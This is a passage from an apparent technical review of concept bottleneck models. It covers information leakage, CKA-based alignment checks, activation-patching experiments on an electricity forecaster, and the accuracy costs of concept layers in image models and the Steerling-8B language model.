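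Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, traced the problem to soft concepts, which are probabilities or scores instead of a plain yes or no. A bird network might give "black wings" a probability of 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for another. Both count as a correct yes, but the later layers can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates the effect with a network that predicts the answer accurately even though the concepts in the data are uninformative about it.

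That paper credits Margeloiu's team with finding leakage in joint training and Mahinpei's with finding it in sequential training. The second finding matters more for choosing α, because sequential training is the limiting case of infinite weight on the concept loss. If leakage occurs even in that case, increasing the weight cannot rule it out.

Havasi and colleagues (2022), among others, argued that leakage makes corrections unpredictable. When a user overwrites a concept's value, they also erase any extra information stored in it, which later layers may have depended on.

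#### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these observations into two scores. Both use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

The *concepts-task leakage* score compares how much the learned concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals:

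$$\text{concepts-task leakage}=\frac{I(\hat c;\,y)-I(c;\,y)}{H(y)}$$

Here ĉ is the learned concept, c is the true label, y is the answer, I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Negative results count as zero, and a network's score is the average over its concepts. The *interconcept leakage* score makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts, to check whether one learned concept contains too much information about another.

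One toy task from Parisini's team has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if at least one of them is. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the first concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. If the network's learned values for that concept fully determine the answer, they remove 100%, and the leakage score is the difference, 0.62. When the team trained networks on this task with λ = 0.01, the learned values for the first concept followed the answer more closely than the concept itself.

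The next table shows why ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this. Each pair of networks has nearly the same concept accuracy and task accuracy. The last column shows how many percentage points each network falls short of a final part trained on true concepts from the start, when all the network's predicted concepts are replaced with their true values. "Soft" networks pass on probabilities, and "logit" networks pass on unbounded scores.

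| Synthetic dataset | Network | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

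The last network is almost always right when it uses its own concepts, but only about a third of the time when it gets the correct ones. Parisini and colleagues chose these pairs because they differ in leakage but not in accuracy, so the table shows that such a gap can occur but doesn't show how common it is.

Across eight datasets, including bird photographs and skin lesions, the concepts-task score correlated with this shortfall at between 0.49 and 0.84. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score also indicated leakage in networks whose first part passes only yes-or-no concepts to the second and whose parts were trained separately, although this design rules out leakage. Both new scores stayed close to zero for those networks.

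#### What the weight does to leakage

When Parisini's team raised the weight on the concept loss, leakage fell but levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10 (α ≈ 0.91), the networks often learned the task poorly, and then either accuracy dropped or leakage rose again. Raising the weight also reduced leakage less in logit networks than in soft ones, and the lowest leakage they reached was higher, because an unbounded score can carry more extra information than a probability.

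The hour-of-day component is a whole block of neurons, so it has even more room for a leaked signal. CKA also differs from the losses in these experiments, so the threshold of 10 may not apply to it. But the general pattern matches the calculation for 0.1z, in which a larger weight shrinks the leaked signal without removing it.

Leakage also depends on what the concepts leave out. When Parisini's team removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts but the final part of the network was linear. Nonlinearity is less of a concern for the electricity network, which has a whole encoder layer and a decoder after the bottleneck. Missing concepts are a problem for it, because the hour and a weighted sum of past values are not enough to work out next week's consumption.

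Nobody has published leakage scores for the electricity network, and Parisini's scores would be hard to apply to it. The bias in mutual information estimates depends on how many numbers a representation has, so subtracting the value for a single hour from the value for a block of neurons is misleading. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested another measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to compute it. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable.

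A simpler test for the electricity network would be to train two small models to forecast consumption, one from the true hour and the other from the hour-of-day component. If the second model forecasts new data clearly better, the component contains information beyond the hour.

### How far the CKA scores can be trusted

A representation can also score high on CKA while containing less than its target, as Cloos and colleagues found when they optimised CKA directly on brain recordings. This can't happen with the hour of day, which is a single number, but it could happen with the linear forecast, which covers 321 customers. A component could match the pattern that most customers share, miss the customers who differ from it, and still score around 0.8.

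Davari and colleagues have criticised CKA for being sensitive to simple transformations of the data, and a single extreme value is enough to show the problem. Suppose a neuron copies the concept perfectly on 95 of 96 examples, but is ten standard deviations too high on the remaining one, where the concept is at its average. The score falls from 1 to 0.49, although the concept is still perfectly readable on the other 95. A shared spike can also raise the score: a neuron and a concept that are otherwise unrelated score about 0.26 if they share one of that size. Electricity consumption can have spikes but the hour of day has none, which is another reason to trust the hour's score more than the linear forecast's.

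#### Three batches of 32

Van Sprang and colleagues calculated their similarity scores on three batches of 32 test windows. With so few examples, CKA can be high by chance. If each window counts as one example, neurons that output pure noise have an average CKA of about 0.03 to 0.18 with an unrelated single-number concept, depending on the number of neurons. Chance scores are much higher for a concept made up of many numbers. For 100 independent noisy neurons and 321 independent noisy targets, the expected score on 32 examples is 0.83, higher than the linear-forecast component's score of 0.80.

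Real consumption data would give a much lower chance score than this, because customers share daily routines and their series are far from independent. The team also seems to have avoided most of the problem, judging by the published scores. In the traffic networks, every part of the encoder scores 0.00 with the day of the week, which would be very unlikely if the team had applied the plain formula to 32 examples. Either every hour within a window counted as an example, which gives about 3,000 per batch if the input is as long as the forecast, or the team used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. In both cases, a score of 0.99 for the hour can't be due to chance.

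The batches may still not represent the whole test set. If the windows in a batch start one hour apart, as they do when a program reads a test set in order, 32 windows of 96 hours cover little more than five days. A component could track the hour closely in one week and less closely in another season. Repeating the calculation on the full test set would settle this without new training.

#### Comparing components with each other

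The sweep over α contains a rough check for leakage that the team did not point out. At α = 1, the forecast has no influence on the bottleneck, so training cannot have put extra information there to improve the forecast. The hour-of-day component still has a similarity of 0.33 with the linear forecast, presumably because both follow the daily cycle. The similarity is nearly the same when the forecast does influence the component, at 0.33 for α = 0.5 and 0.34 for α = 0.7.

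The check found no sign that the forecasting task added information about the linear forecast to the hour component. This is mildly reassuring, but the score used in the check would miss anything carried at a small scale, and the check covers only one of the many quantities that could leak.

### The clock experiment

Van Sprang's team also tested their components by editing them. The experiment uses activation patching, in which researchers run a network on a clean and a corrupted input, copy some activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and see how much of the original behaviour returns. For the electricity network, it works as follows:

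1. Run the network on the correct consumption data and timestamps, and save the activations of the hour-of-day component.
2. Delay the input timestamps by a fixed number of hours, from 1 to 23, and leave the consumption data as they are.
3. Run the network again with the wrong timestamps. In the bottleneck layer, replace the hour-of-day component with the saved activations, and leave the other two components on the wrong clock.
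4. Compare the forecast error with the error on the delayed timestamps without the replacement, and with the original error.

The replacement brought the error close to its original level at every delay with the feed-forward bottleneck, but made forecasts worse at small delays with the attention bottleneck. In the 2026 version, Van Sprang and colleagues discuss only the feed-forward result in the text, though the chart still shows both.

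In the 2024 version they suggest that attention heads may represent time in a more complex way. Their similarity scores point to a more specific explanation. At α = 0.3, the free head of the attention bottleneck has a similarity of 0.67 with the hour of day, compared with 0.29 for the free component of the feed-forward bottleneck. If the experiment used these networks, the free head probably carried a second copy of the hour of day, which the replacement did not correct. At a delay of two hours, both copies in an unedited network are slightly wrong but agree with each other. Correcting only one makes them inconsistent, which could well be worse than leaving both slightly wrong.

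Some similarity with the hour is harmless because consumption has its own daily rhythm and the delay doesn't change the consumption data. Replacing the free head as well would test the explanation directly.

#### What the recovery establishes

The feed-forward result is good evidence that the network's clock is in one component. With no residual connection, everything the encoder passes on must go through the three components. Replacing all three would restore the original forecast exactly, provided the delay affects only the encoder. Replacing just one restores nearly all of it, so the other two contribute little of the clock information the forecast needs.

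The third encoder layer reads the bottleneck's output, so correcting the clock in the bottleneck corrects it for that layer too. Intervening only in the bottleneck therefore doesn't show that the network uses this concept in no other encoder layer, although Van Sprang and colleagues also draw that conclusion. In the network at α = 0.7, parts of the third layer have a similarity of up to 0.86 with the hour.

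The experiment also can't detect leakage into the hour component, because the edit restores the entire component from a run on the same consumption data, as the appendix to *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers* shows. A test for leakage would take the replacement from the same hour in a different week. The forecast should stay the same if the component holds only the hour, so a change would show that the forecast depends on something else in the component.

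The method has no practical advantage as a repair for wrong timestamps. The saved activations come from a run with the correct timestamps, so anyone who can perform the edit could give the network those timestamps directly. The method is useful as a test of the network's internal structure.

#### The missing control

Neither version of the paper describes the same experiment on a network trained with α = 0. That network would have the same three components and no residual connection, but no alignment loss, so any difference in the results would come from the loss. There are several possible outcomes:

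- *The error recovers only slightly.* The clock would then be spread over all three components, and the alignment loss would deserve the credit for gathering it in one. This seems the most likely result, since the three components at α = 0 have similar scores with the hour, between 0.33 and 0.38.
- *The error recovers almost completely.* The alignment loss would then be unnecessary for this kind of editing, however much it raises the similarity score.
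- *The delay does little damage to begin with.* An ordinary network might infer the time of day from the consumption data and mostly ignore the timestamps. The alignment loss would then have made the network depend on a clock that can be wrong. In the aligned feed-forward network, the error without the edit seems to reach about 1, judging by the scale of the chart, which is as bad as always predicting the mean.

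To tell these outcomes apart, the control would have to replace each of the three components in turn, because without an alignment loss there is no reason to expect the clock in the second one. The aligned network should get the same test, and there replacing the first or third component should have almost no effect.

A result from image models shows that the second outcome is possible in principle. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a bird classifier without an alignment loss, but added a loss on the answers it gave after he overwrote some of its neurons with the true concept values. The network learned to respond correctly to these edits. The neurons also came to predict the concepts they stood for, with an average area under the ROC curve of 81%. (This is the chance that a neuron ranks a random image with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.) His training still used the true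 concept values, which training an electricity network at α = 0 would not, so this result can't replace the control.

### Ways of containing leakage

One response to leakage is to give the extra information its own channel. Van Sprang and colleagues present their free component as a side channel that people can monitor. They feed the decoder one component at a time, with the others set to zero, and plot the resulting forecast. The free component seems to capture fast changes, such as a small second peak in daily demand.

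From this, a user can tell roughly what the free component does, but the same information can still leak into the concept components. No loss penalises duplicates, and the free head in the attention bottleneck seems to contain one. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a network may rely on its side channel so heavily that the concepts hardly matter. The clock experiment rules this out for the hour in the feed-forward network, but nobody has run a similar test on the linear forecast.

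Havasi's team combined a side channel with yes-or-no concepts, which leave no way to pass on extra information. A network could similarly pass on the hour of day as one of 24 values, but a linear forecast for 321 customers has no such simple form.

Another approach penalises the extra information directly. The minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues predicts each concept from its representation, as usual, but also predicts the representation from the concept, so anything in the representation that it can't predict from the concept counts as an error. For the component (c, 0.1z), with a squared error, the extra penalty would be 0.01, 200 times the CKA penalty of 0.00005. The network could still shrink z further, unless training also adds noise to the component. If the noise is the same size as 0.1z, multiplying the component by ten amplifies both equally, so the next layer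 can recover only half of z's variance.

#### Concept embeddings

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, are designed to allow a concept's representation to contain information beyond the concept itself. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. A user who corrects the concept sets the probability to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Both vectors contain the extra information, so the correction doesn't destroy it.

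Parisini's team found that as they strengthened the concept supervision, each vector held more information about its own concept but also more about the other concepts, which makes the concepts harder to interpret. No setting they tried increased the information about a vector's own concept without also increasing the information about the others. They also looked at earlier results on bird photographs, where removing up to 90% of the concepts had left task accuracy essentially unchanged. This suggests that the model's answer depends mostly on the extra information in the vectors.

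They also found a subtler problem, which they call *alignment leakage*. Because these models are trained with corrections, the vector for the true state of a concept can become a better clue to the answer than the vector for the false state. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. Parisini's team found this in two of five datasets. A good response to corrections is therefore weaker evidence of interpretability in these models than in ordinary concept bottlenecks.

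#### Disentangled representations

Marconato and colleagues (2022) took a different approach with GlanceNets, which, according to van Sprang's team, prevent leakage by matching the representation to the process that generated the data. The method uses disentangled representation learning, which tries to give each underlying factor its own part of the representation.

This would suit the sine-wave series, where the researchers know all the factors because they chose them. For real electricity data, nobody has a complete list. The factors are also correlated, since temperature and working hours both vary with the time of day. If a component for the hour also predicts temperature, this may be leakage or a true fact about the hour, and distinguishing them requires knowing how temperature normally varies with the hour.

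#### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks need some leakage when the concepts are incomplete. He calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept is in the part that a user edits. To encourage this, he also trains the network on the task loss it would have if all its concepts were set to their true values.

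He tested the idea on a bird network with 22 concept neurons and 500 free ones. With the added loss, the network responded well to corrections. It predicted the concepts about as accurately as a network without leakage and was far more accurate on the task. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in each network's final layer. With the added loss, an average of 4.3 of the five were the same as in the network without leakage, close to the 4.5 shared by two copies of that network. Without the added loss, only 2.0 were the same.

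The comparison of weights is less convincing than it looks, because five hundred small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and a small weight on a neuron with large values can have a large effect. The free neurons must contribute a lot, since the network does better after several corrections than the leak-free network does with all 22 concepts correct. A user who sees only the 22 concepts would therefore miss much of the reason for the answer.

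Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that if the concepts are incomplete, they can't fully explain the answers of a network without leakage either. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. Their example is a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, and no concept covers this, the network may store it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Parisini and colleagues would not use a concept-based model for this task unless more concepts were available.

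The two sides are partly discussing extra information held in different places. In the bird network, 500 separate neurons hold it, and a correction does not change them. In the biopsy example, it is inside a named concept, where it misleads anyone who reads or edits that concept. The electricity network has a free component for the first kind of leakage, but none of its published tests measure leakage into the named concepts.

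## Accuracy costs in image and language models

An electricity forecaster can be fairly accurate using only the time of day and a weighted sum of past values, but distinguishing 200 bird species or predicting the next word of a text requires more concepts. Concept networks tend to lose more accuracy on these harder tasks, but the loss depends as much on how strictly researchers limit leakage as on the task. In one strict comparison on images, the best design was 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, and an older design was 14 to 19 points less accurate. The figures for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, come from its developer, which compares it with other groups' models rather than with an identical model without concepts.

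### How random words can match an ordinary network

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that concept bottleneck models are often much less accurate than "black-box" networks, which have no readable concepts, once researchers control for leakage. They build their models from a trained black box, keeping all its layers fixed except the last. The fixed layers turn each image into a list of numbers called features. A new concept layer computes one score per concept from the features, and a linear classifier computes the answer from the scores. The researchers train the concept layer only on concept labels and the classifier only on the answers, as in the sequential training of Koh's team, so the task cannot distort the concepts during training.

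Information can still leak, because a linear layer with enough outputs loses nothing. Suppose an image has 512 features and the concept layer computes 512 scores, each a random weighted sum of the features. This layer is almost certainly invertible, so the classifier can undo the mixing and reproduce the black box's answers exactly. The scores could then be named after any 512 concepts. According to earlier work that De Santis's team cite, about half as many scores as features can be enough. Their own bird network has 278 concepts for 512 features. Their network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 2,648 concepts for 2,048 features.

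To see how much accuracy can come from leakage, the team replaced the concept names with random words, such as "bird pizza", and had software label the photographs for them. One of the systems they tested, VLG-CBM, first assigns each concept to certain species, then looks for it only in photographs of those species. A concept assigned to only one species is therefore almost a label for that species. With random words, VLG-CBM nearly matched the black box's accuracy using only one or two concepts per decision. When the team searched for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random concepts.

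A paper that reports no loss of accuracy therefore needs a control of this kind.

### Five concepts per decision

De Santis and colleagues limit leakage by restricting how many concepts a decision can depend on. For one image and one possible answer, a concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight in the classifier. They sort these contributions from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. The average count over all images and answers is the *number of contributing concepts* (NCC).

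In one image of a melanoma, the five largest concept contributions are 5.0, 1.03, 0.76, 0.75 and 0.03, and the other 68 concepts together add almost nothing. The total is about 7.57, and 95% of that is 7.19. The three largest contributions add up to 6.79 and the four largest to 7.54, so it takes four concepts to reach 95%.

The team trained classifiers with different weight penalties and compared designs at the same NCC. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy loss in percentage points at an NCC of 5, followed in brackets by the average loss over six NCC levels from 5 to 30.

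| Dataset | Black-box accuracy | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM, every image searched | M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 18.6 (5.6) | 7.6 (4.4) | 3.0 (2.5) |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.4% | 17.9 (11.8) | 14.8 (6.8) | 6.6 (3.9) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 76.2% | 14.0 (7.1) | not run | 4.0 (2.5) |

LF-CBM and VLG-CBM get their concepts by asking a language model what each category looks like, while M-CBM takes its concepts from the black-box model. The team that designed M-CBM ran the whole comparison and altered VLG-CBM to remove the leak. The team left VLG-CBM out on ImageNet because the labelling would have taken about 300 days on one GPU. A fourth design lost even more accuracy, but it uses a different network for its features, so the concepts aren't the only cause of the drop.

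The numbers in brackets are smaller partly because the models behind them allow more leakage. On birds, M-CBM was about as accurate with random words as with real concepts when decisions used ten or more of them. The loss at five concepts is therefore a better estimate, though leakage still affects it. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that M-CBM with random words does much better than chance even under their limit.

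Losses are larger under an older, stricter count, the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), which is the average number of nonzero weights per category, whatever the image. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM loses 4.1 points on birds, 10.0 on skin lesions and 4.9 on ImageNet. With seven kinds of lesion, this allows only 35 nonzero weights in the whole classifier, and the network used 29 concepts instead of the 47 it used at an NCC of 5. De Santis and colleagues object that NEC penalizes tasks with few categories, because one category may need many concepts across different images even if each image needs only a few. So some of the extra loss comes from using fewer concepts and is weak evidence about leakage.

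Even M-CBM's losses look larger when expressed as relative increases in error. The black box misidentifies 23.3% of the birds and M-CBM 26.3%, which is 13% more errors. The increase is 17% on ImageNet and 32% on skin lesions. In the forecasting benchmarks, the feed-forward bottleneck raised squared error by about 3% on average. The two error measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the loss on these tasks isn't as small as it is in forecasting.

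### Concepts taken from the black box

M-CBM finds its concepts in four steps:

1. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to rewrite the black box's features using a few active units at a time, out of a larger set. The team discard units that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1 looks at ten images that activate a unit strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name for what they have in common.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
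4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and the sparse classifier learns from the concept layer's scores.

The team train the concept layer to learn what the labels show, rather than using the autoencoder's units as that layer, because a proposed name for a unit is only a guess at what it represents.

Concepts from the black box should be relevant and visible in the images, because the network already uses them. A language model can suggest concepts that are irrelevant or not visible, as when it suggested "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. On birds, M-CBM's concept scores ranked an image with the concept above one without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for the altered VLG-CBM. Each design was judged on its own concepts and automatic labels, so this shows that M-CBM's concepts are easier to learn, not that they are correct.

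Better labels may explain as much of the improvement as better concepts do, because VLG-CBM uses an object detector for labelling instead of GPT-4.1. De Santis's team repeated the experiment with an open-source model for naming and labelling. At an NCC of 5, the loss grew from 3.0 to 5.3 points on birds, from 6.6 to 12.0 on skin lesions, and from 4.0 to 19.4 on ImageNet, which is worse than LF-CBM's 14.0. The open-source model gave many units similar, generic names, so merging duplicates left 1,768 ImageNet concepts instead of 2,648. Taking concepts from the black box therefore doesn't keep the loss small unless the labels are also good.

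The bird results also suggest leakage. With the open-source model, the ranking score fell from 90% to 74%, but accuracy averaged over the six levels fell only from 74.2% to 74.0%. It should have fallen further if the classifier relied on what the concepts mean. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird and skin-lesion tasks may be more prone to leakage than ImageNet because telling fewer categories apart takes less information.

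Part of M-CBM's accuracy loss on ImageNet probably arises before any concept is named. When the image features were rebuilt from only the autoencoder units that were kept, the black box retained 96.6% of its accuracy. On an accuracy of 76%, that is a loss of about 2.6 points, compared with M-CBM's total loss of 4.0. The concept layer takes the original features as input, so the autoencoder sets no hard limit on accuracy, but concepts named from the kept units may omit some of the information the network uses.

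The published uncertainty is also too small. M-CBM's accuracy varies by about 0.2 points or less across three seeds, but all three used the same labels, and using a different labelling model changed the results by several points.

This method also limits the user's choice of concepts. A radiologist who wants to correct the network's judgment about a bone spur needs a network with a concept for bone spurs, but M-CBM offers only the concepts the black box happened to learn. Its smaller drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show how far accuracy would fall if the network had to use the concepts of a particular profession.

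### Targets that nobody has to read

Some researchers train networks so that their representations resemble brain recordings or human judgements of similarity. They want networks that are more robust or more like people, and the trained representations may be no easier to interpret. This work is relevant to how an alignment loss affects accuracy, but not to how much it improves interpretability.

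#### Recordings from monkeys

*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) uses a CKA loss, as the electricity network does. The loss aligns a network's representations with activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage in their visual system. Dapello, Kar and colleagues started with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and continued its training on a classification loss plus the CKA loss, trying different weights on the CKA loss.

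The networks that resembled the recordings more closely also made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to cause a wrong answer. Both correlations were above 0.8. As with the birds on swapped backgrounds, the same alignment loss can appear to help or hurt depending on the test images.

#### Human similarity judgements

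In an odd-one-out task, people see three images and pick the one that is least like the other two. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) uses a large collection of these choices to transform the representations of trained networks. Its "naive" transform is fitted only to reproduce the human choices, and it can damage the network's finer distinctions, which matter for other tasks.

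For example, suppose a representation places one dog breed at (10, 1), another at (10, −1), and a truck at (−10, 0). The truck is clearly the odd one out. Dividing the second number by ten moves the dogs to (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), but the truck is still the odd one out, so human odd-one-out choices give no reason to avoid this change. However, the distance between the breeds has fallen from 2 to 0.2. If the first number varies by 0.5 from photo to photo, a classifier that has one example of each breed and picks the nearer one will now often be wrong.

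A new linear classifier trained on plenty of data could scale the second number back up and lose no accuracy. Accuracy falls when there are few training examples or when a method relies on distances.

Muttenthaler's team therefore added a second term to the loss. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes this term as preserving the local similarity structure of the original representation, so images that were close neighbours tend to stay close. The resulting transform, gLocal, performed well at learning from a few examples and at detecting anomalies, and it matched human judgements almost as well as the naive transform. Most of the conflict between matching human judgements and performing well on other tasks therefore came from the naive method, and could be removed with a better loss.

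The earlier *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) helps explain why this was possible. Similarity to human judgements was uncorrelated with ImageNet accuracy among networks trained on ImageNet, and negatively correlated with it among networks trained on images with text. However, a linear transform raised the similarity substantially. The networks therefore already contained much of the information needed to match human judgements, but simple distances between their representations didn't reflect it.

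The odd-one-out results suggest that concept training should be tested on more than the original task. The electricity network only forecasts electricity, so its benchmark error covers everything it does. A network that other people will adapt to new tasks could keep its accuracy on the original task and still become less useful.

### Language models with concept layers

Concepts for language are harder to list than those for birds, and labelling them in a large body of text is expensive. An earlier design for classifying text used GPT-4 to label the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) addressed the labelling expense with a design that doesn't need GPT-4 labels and can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. The design also covers text generation, where the concepts have to be useful for predicting every next word instead of one final label.

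Steerling-8B applies the idea during the training of a general language model. Its developer, Guide Labs, built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with them. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model in February, and the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how it works. Just before the output layer, the model's representation is a sum of three parts:

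$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, combines the named concepts. The second, û, combines about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns itself. The third, ε, is the remainder that the other two do not reproduce. The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to the score of a possible word can be calculated exactly. Together, the unnamed concepts and the remainder act as a very large free component.

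Guide Labs added three losses to the ordinary language loss. One trains the named concepts on the labels, one trains the unnamed concepts to fill in what the named ones miss, and one penalises overlap between the two sets of concepts. All four losses had equal weight in the later stages of training, but the concept loss, which is an average over all 33,000 concepts, was only about 0.002 at the end, while the language loss was about 2.7.

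The average is small mainly because each example contains only a tiny fraction of the concepts, as with the 15,000 image concepts of Shi's team. If each passage had ten labels, a model that gave every concept the same very low probability would already score about 0.003.

#### With and without the concepts

Guide Labs' fairest comparison used smaller models. They trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that fills in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. They trained each kind with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. According to the web summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the models with concepts improve with the "same slope and a small constant gap".

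In the technical report's fits, loss falls faster with computing power for models trained with concepts than for models trained without them. A thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the loss of next-token models by 38% with concepts and 34% without. For models that fill in masks, the figures are 39% and 31%. The 90% confidence intervals of the slopes don't overlap in either case. The extra loss from adding concepts therefore shrank over the range that Guide Labs tested.

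Guide Labs attribute the concept models' steeper slope to the concept library, which stays the same size while the rest of the model grows. The library takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model whose other layers have 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. By their account, this makes the smallest models' losses unusually high, so the slope is not a reason to expect the concept models to catch up. The results are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow rapidly in this range, but they don't establish how large the gap is at 8 billion parameters.

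From the small models, Guide Labs predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. Guide Labs cites this result as a sign that its method is predictable, but the higher loss means that the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability than forecast, on a geometric average. The gap could be a sign that concepts raise the loss more at a larger scale, or it could come from problems in the training run.

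In tests with billion-parameter models, Guide Labs removed the remainder ε, so that all information had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts. The models lost so much capability that Guide Labs kept the remainder in its design. This suggests that even about 130,000 concepts, most of them free to represent anything, could not carry all the information the models needed.

The other experiment concerned editing. After its main training, Steerling-8B often failed to respond when researchers added a concept to its representation, so Guide Labs added short phases with two losses that teach it to respond. They trained the model on 10 billion tokens with and without these phases. With the phases, average accuracy over five benchmarks fell from 52.0% to 51.9%, and the editing success score rose from 1.09 to 1.19 on a scale of 0 to 2. Making the concepts easier to edit therefore barely reduced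 accuracy here, but this is a single pair of runs, and both models already had the concept module.

#### Steerling-8B against other models

Guide Labs compare the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with six open models of similar size from other developers, using those developers' published scores for most of them. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks and the other models average 57.8%, so it is about 6 points behind, or 11% in relative terms. Guide Labs stress that the others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and say that Steerling-8B is ahead of those that used a comparable amount.

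That is true of LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B, which score 48.2% and 49.3%, but not of LLaDA 8B, which scores 61.8%. All three used about twice as much computing power as Steerling-8B. LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling-8B because both fill in masked tokens. The difference between them is larger after further training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B scores 33.6% and LLaDA scores 54.7% on a different set of benchmarks.

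The concepts may have little to do with the 6-point difference from the other models. Guide Labs found that it had masked too many tokens late in training, which hurt the model's performance on knowledge questions, and that its data contained too little mathematics and code. A short second stage of training that corrected both errors raised the average on one set of benchmarks by 10 points, so such errors can matter more than the whole 6-point difference. Measuring how much the concepts reduce accuracy would require a comparison with an identical 8-billion-parameter model trained without them.

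#### Leakage in Steerling-8B

To limit leakage, Guide Labs randomly replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones for much of the training, so the language loss could push other information into the predictions less often. They phased this out by the end of the second stage because no labels are available when people use the model.

The penalty on overlap discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, whereas nothing discourages the electricity network's free component from doing so. The penalty doesn't limit what other information a named concept can carry. Overlap also rose after training on instructions, from 1.55 to 2.86 on Guide Labs' measure, which is higher than it was before the second stage.

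Guide Labs also calculate that, after the second stage, 88% of the contributions to the model's output scores come through concepts. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so a prediction could score well on this measure while depending almost entirely on unnamed ones.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable while the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, because any active concept changes the output scores unless its contributions cancel out. But the sum doesn't show that the activation represents only the concept in its label. A concept labelled "state elections" could also carry information about a news article's style, and Guide Labs' calculation would attribute the effect of both to elections. The test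 with random words that De Santis's team used on birds would help check for this too.

### What predicts the loss

Results from different fields use different measures, so the table below is only a rough comparison. It also includes the earlier forecasting, X-ray and bird experiments.

| Task and target | Compared with | Change in accuracy | Limit on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: hour and linear forecast | Same-size network without a bottleneck | Squared error 2% higher | None |
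| Knee X-rays: 10 clinical findings | Ordinary network | Grade error 5% lower | None |
| Birds: 112 attributes, joint training | Ordinary network | 2.4 points lower | None |
| Birds: 278 concepts from the black box | Black box with the same features | 3.0 points lower | About five concepts per decision |
| ImageNet: 2,648 concepts from the black box | Black box with the same features | 4.0 points lower | About five concepts per decision |
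| Skin lesions: 73 concepts from the black box | Black box with the same features | 6.6 points lower | About five concepts per decision |
| Language: response to edited concepts | Same training without the editing losses | 0.1 points lower | Partial |

How strictly researchers limit leakage has the clearest effect, because they can vary it while keeping the network's features and concept layer the same. LF-CBM loses 18.6 points on birds with five concepts per decision, but an average of 5.6 points over the six levels. Researchers using the same concepts and photographs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether interpretability greatly reduces accuracy.

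A complete set of concepts also seems to reduce the loss of accuracy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of good labels. M-CBM's advantage on ImageNet disappeared with a weaker labelling model, which produced fewer and less reliable concepts. On knee X-rays, where concept training did not reduce accuracy, the concepts were relevant and carefully labelled.

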